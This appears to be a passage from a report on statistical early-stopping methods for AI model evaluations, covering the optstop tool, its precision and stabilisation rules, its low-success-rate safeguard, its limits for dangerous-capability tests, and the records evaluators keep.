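An evaluator that checks its results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look convincing will make more mistakes than it expects. If two models are equally good and the evaluator compares them five times during a test at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has about a 14 percent chance of wrongly declaring a difference. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses Pocock's method, which sets a stricter significance level for every check. With five checks, the level is about 1.6 percent, which keeps the overall risk at 5 percent.

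The British institute's open-source tool, optstop, aims for a precise estimate instead of a verdict. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains how it works. After each batch of results, the software calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It does this for repeated attempts at one task and for a whole group of tasks, and can stop testing at either level under two rules:

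- *Precision.* The interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A width of 5 percentage points means the estimate is good to about 2.5 points either way, by default with 97 percent probability.
- *Stabilisation.* The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The software fits a line to its recent widths and stops when the slope is close to zero, unless the slope is becoming steeper.

If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

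A safeguard delays stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent. By default, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the precision rule, so a target of 5 points becomes 1 point. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings that combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting used about 200 tasks from a public benchmark, with ten attempts per task, or roughly 2,000 attempts in total. The software recorded when it would have stopped but let every test finish, so Pilditch could compare the shortened result with the full one. Stopping early would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the attempts. It would have changed the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

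Savings were smallest for pass-or-fail scores and middling performance, where a single attempt gives the least information about the average. They also depended on the design. In a smaller trial with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, savings at the same precision target were 46 to 52 percent on two pass-or-fail benchmarks.

### Long tests of dangerous capabilities

The safeguard takes effect at a success rate of 1 percent, so it was never triggered in Pilditch's nine settings, where the lowest rate was about 5 percent. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65 percent. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a rate of 2.7 percent. With it, the software continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8 percent.

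In that trial, the safeguard applied when the estimated success rate was below 10 percent, instead of the default 1 percent. The estimate after 120 attempts was 2.7 percent, so the default might not have prevented the early stop. An evaluator looking for rare successes should probably raise this threshold. The software's statistical model for pass-or-fail tasks cannot represent a success rate below 0.25 percent on any task, so it is unsuitable for estimating a danger that appears once in a thousand attempts.

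Many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than these benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator can afford only 20 attempts at a simulated network attack, and all 20 fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the rate to within 5 points, so the precision rule would save nothing. AISI acknowledges that smaller designs may save fewer attempts, but notes that cutting even a few long ones can save a lot of money.

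An evaluator can also estimate the average score accurately and still miss the result that matters. In three settings, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, each at a different task, leaving the rest of the 200 tasks untried. This hardly changed the average score. But if the only task on which the model could design a working attack had been among those untried, the evaluator would have missed it, much as short tests missed hidden failures in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment.

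The method also assumes that the order of attempts does not matter. This assumption fails when experts probe a model, because they deliberately change their prompts and tools as they learn. A score can also have a narrow interval and still be too low because of a fixed token limit.

The intervals may be too narrow. In a simulation with pass-or-fail scores, intervals meant to contain the true average 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time.

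Safety evaluations can still use early stopping, but the rule should treat success and failure differently. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing software, suggests skipping further attempts at a task after consistent successes or consistent failures. A few successes at a dangerous task may be enough to show that a model can do it, but a model that fails a few times might still succeed on a later attempt. An evaluator could therefore allow early stopping after successes and otherwise require a fixed minimum number of attempts, including at least one at every task. The evaluator should first run optstop in the mode that only records where it would have stopped, and check whether any important successes came after that point.

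### Records and warning signs

An evaluator needs a record of each round of testing to judge whether it divided its budget well. The record should include the following:

| Record | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Scores | Every model's score on each screen, including models below the threshold, with the test version and token budget |
| Intervals | Both ends, the method, and the sources of error it covers |
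| Chosen rule | The rule for awarding slots, dated before anyone saw the scores, and any exceptions with reasons |
| Random draw | The models in the draw, each one's chance, the random numbers used, and any refusals |
| Results | Weeks planned and used, the week of each serious finding, why testing stopped, and what the developer did |

The timing of findings shows whether the tests are long enough. Under the curve in the 60-week example, about 11 percent of findings from six-week tests should come in the last week. If the curve is right, four or more of ten findings would come that late less than 2 percent of the time, so seeing that many would mean the tests are probably too short. The average time to a finding is misleadingly low, only 2.5 weeks in the example, because it leaves out dangers that take longer than six weeks to find. Occasionally running one evaluation for twice as long would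 show what the others miss.

If models from the random reserve turn out to be dangerous as often as those chosen by rank, or if deep evaluations find no more danger in high scorers than in models that barely passed, the evaluator should spend more on the screen or stop ranking by it. A few such results could be chance, so the evaluator should combine results from several rounds before deciding.

A second team can check whether testing was deep enough by re-examining a model that the first team cleared. If the second team finds a serious danger within days, the first team probably needed better methods, not more time. If reports regularly reach developers after release, the evaluator should test fewer models or spend less time on each, even if the formula recommends otherwise.
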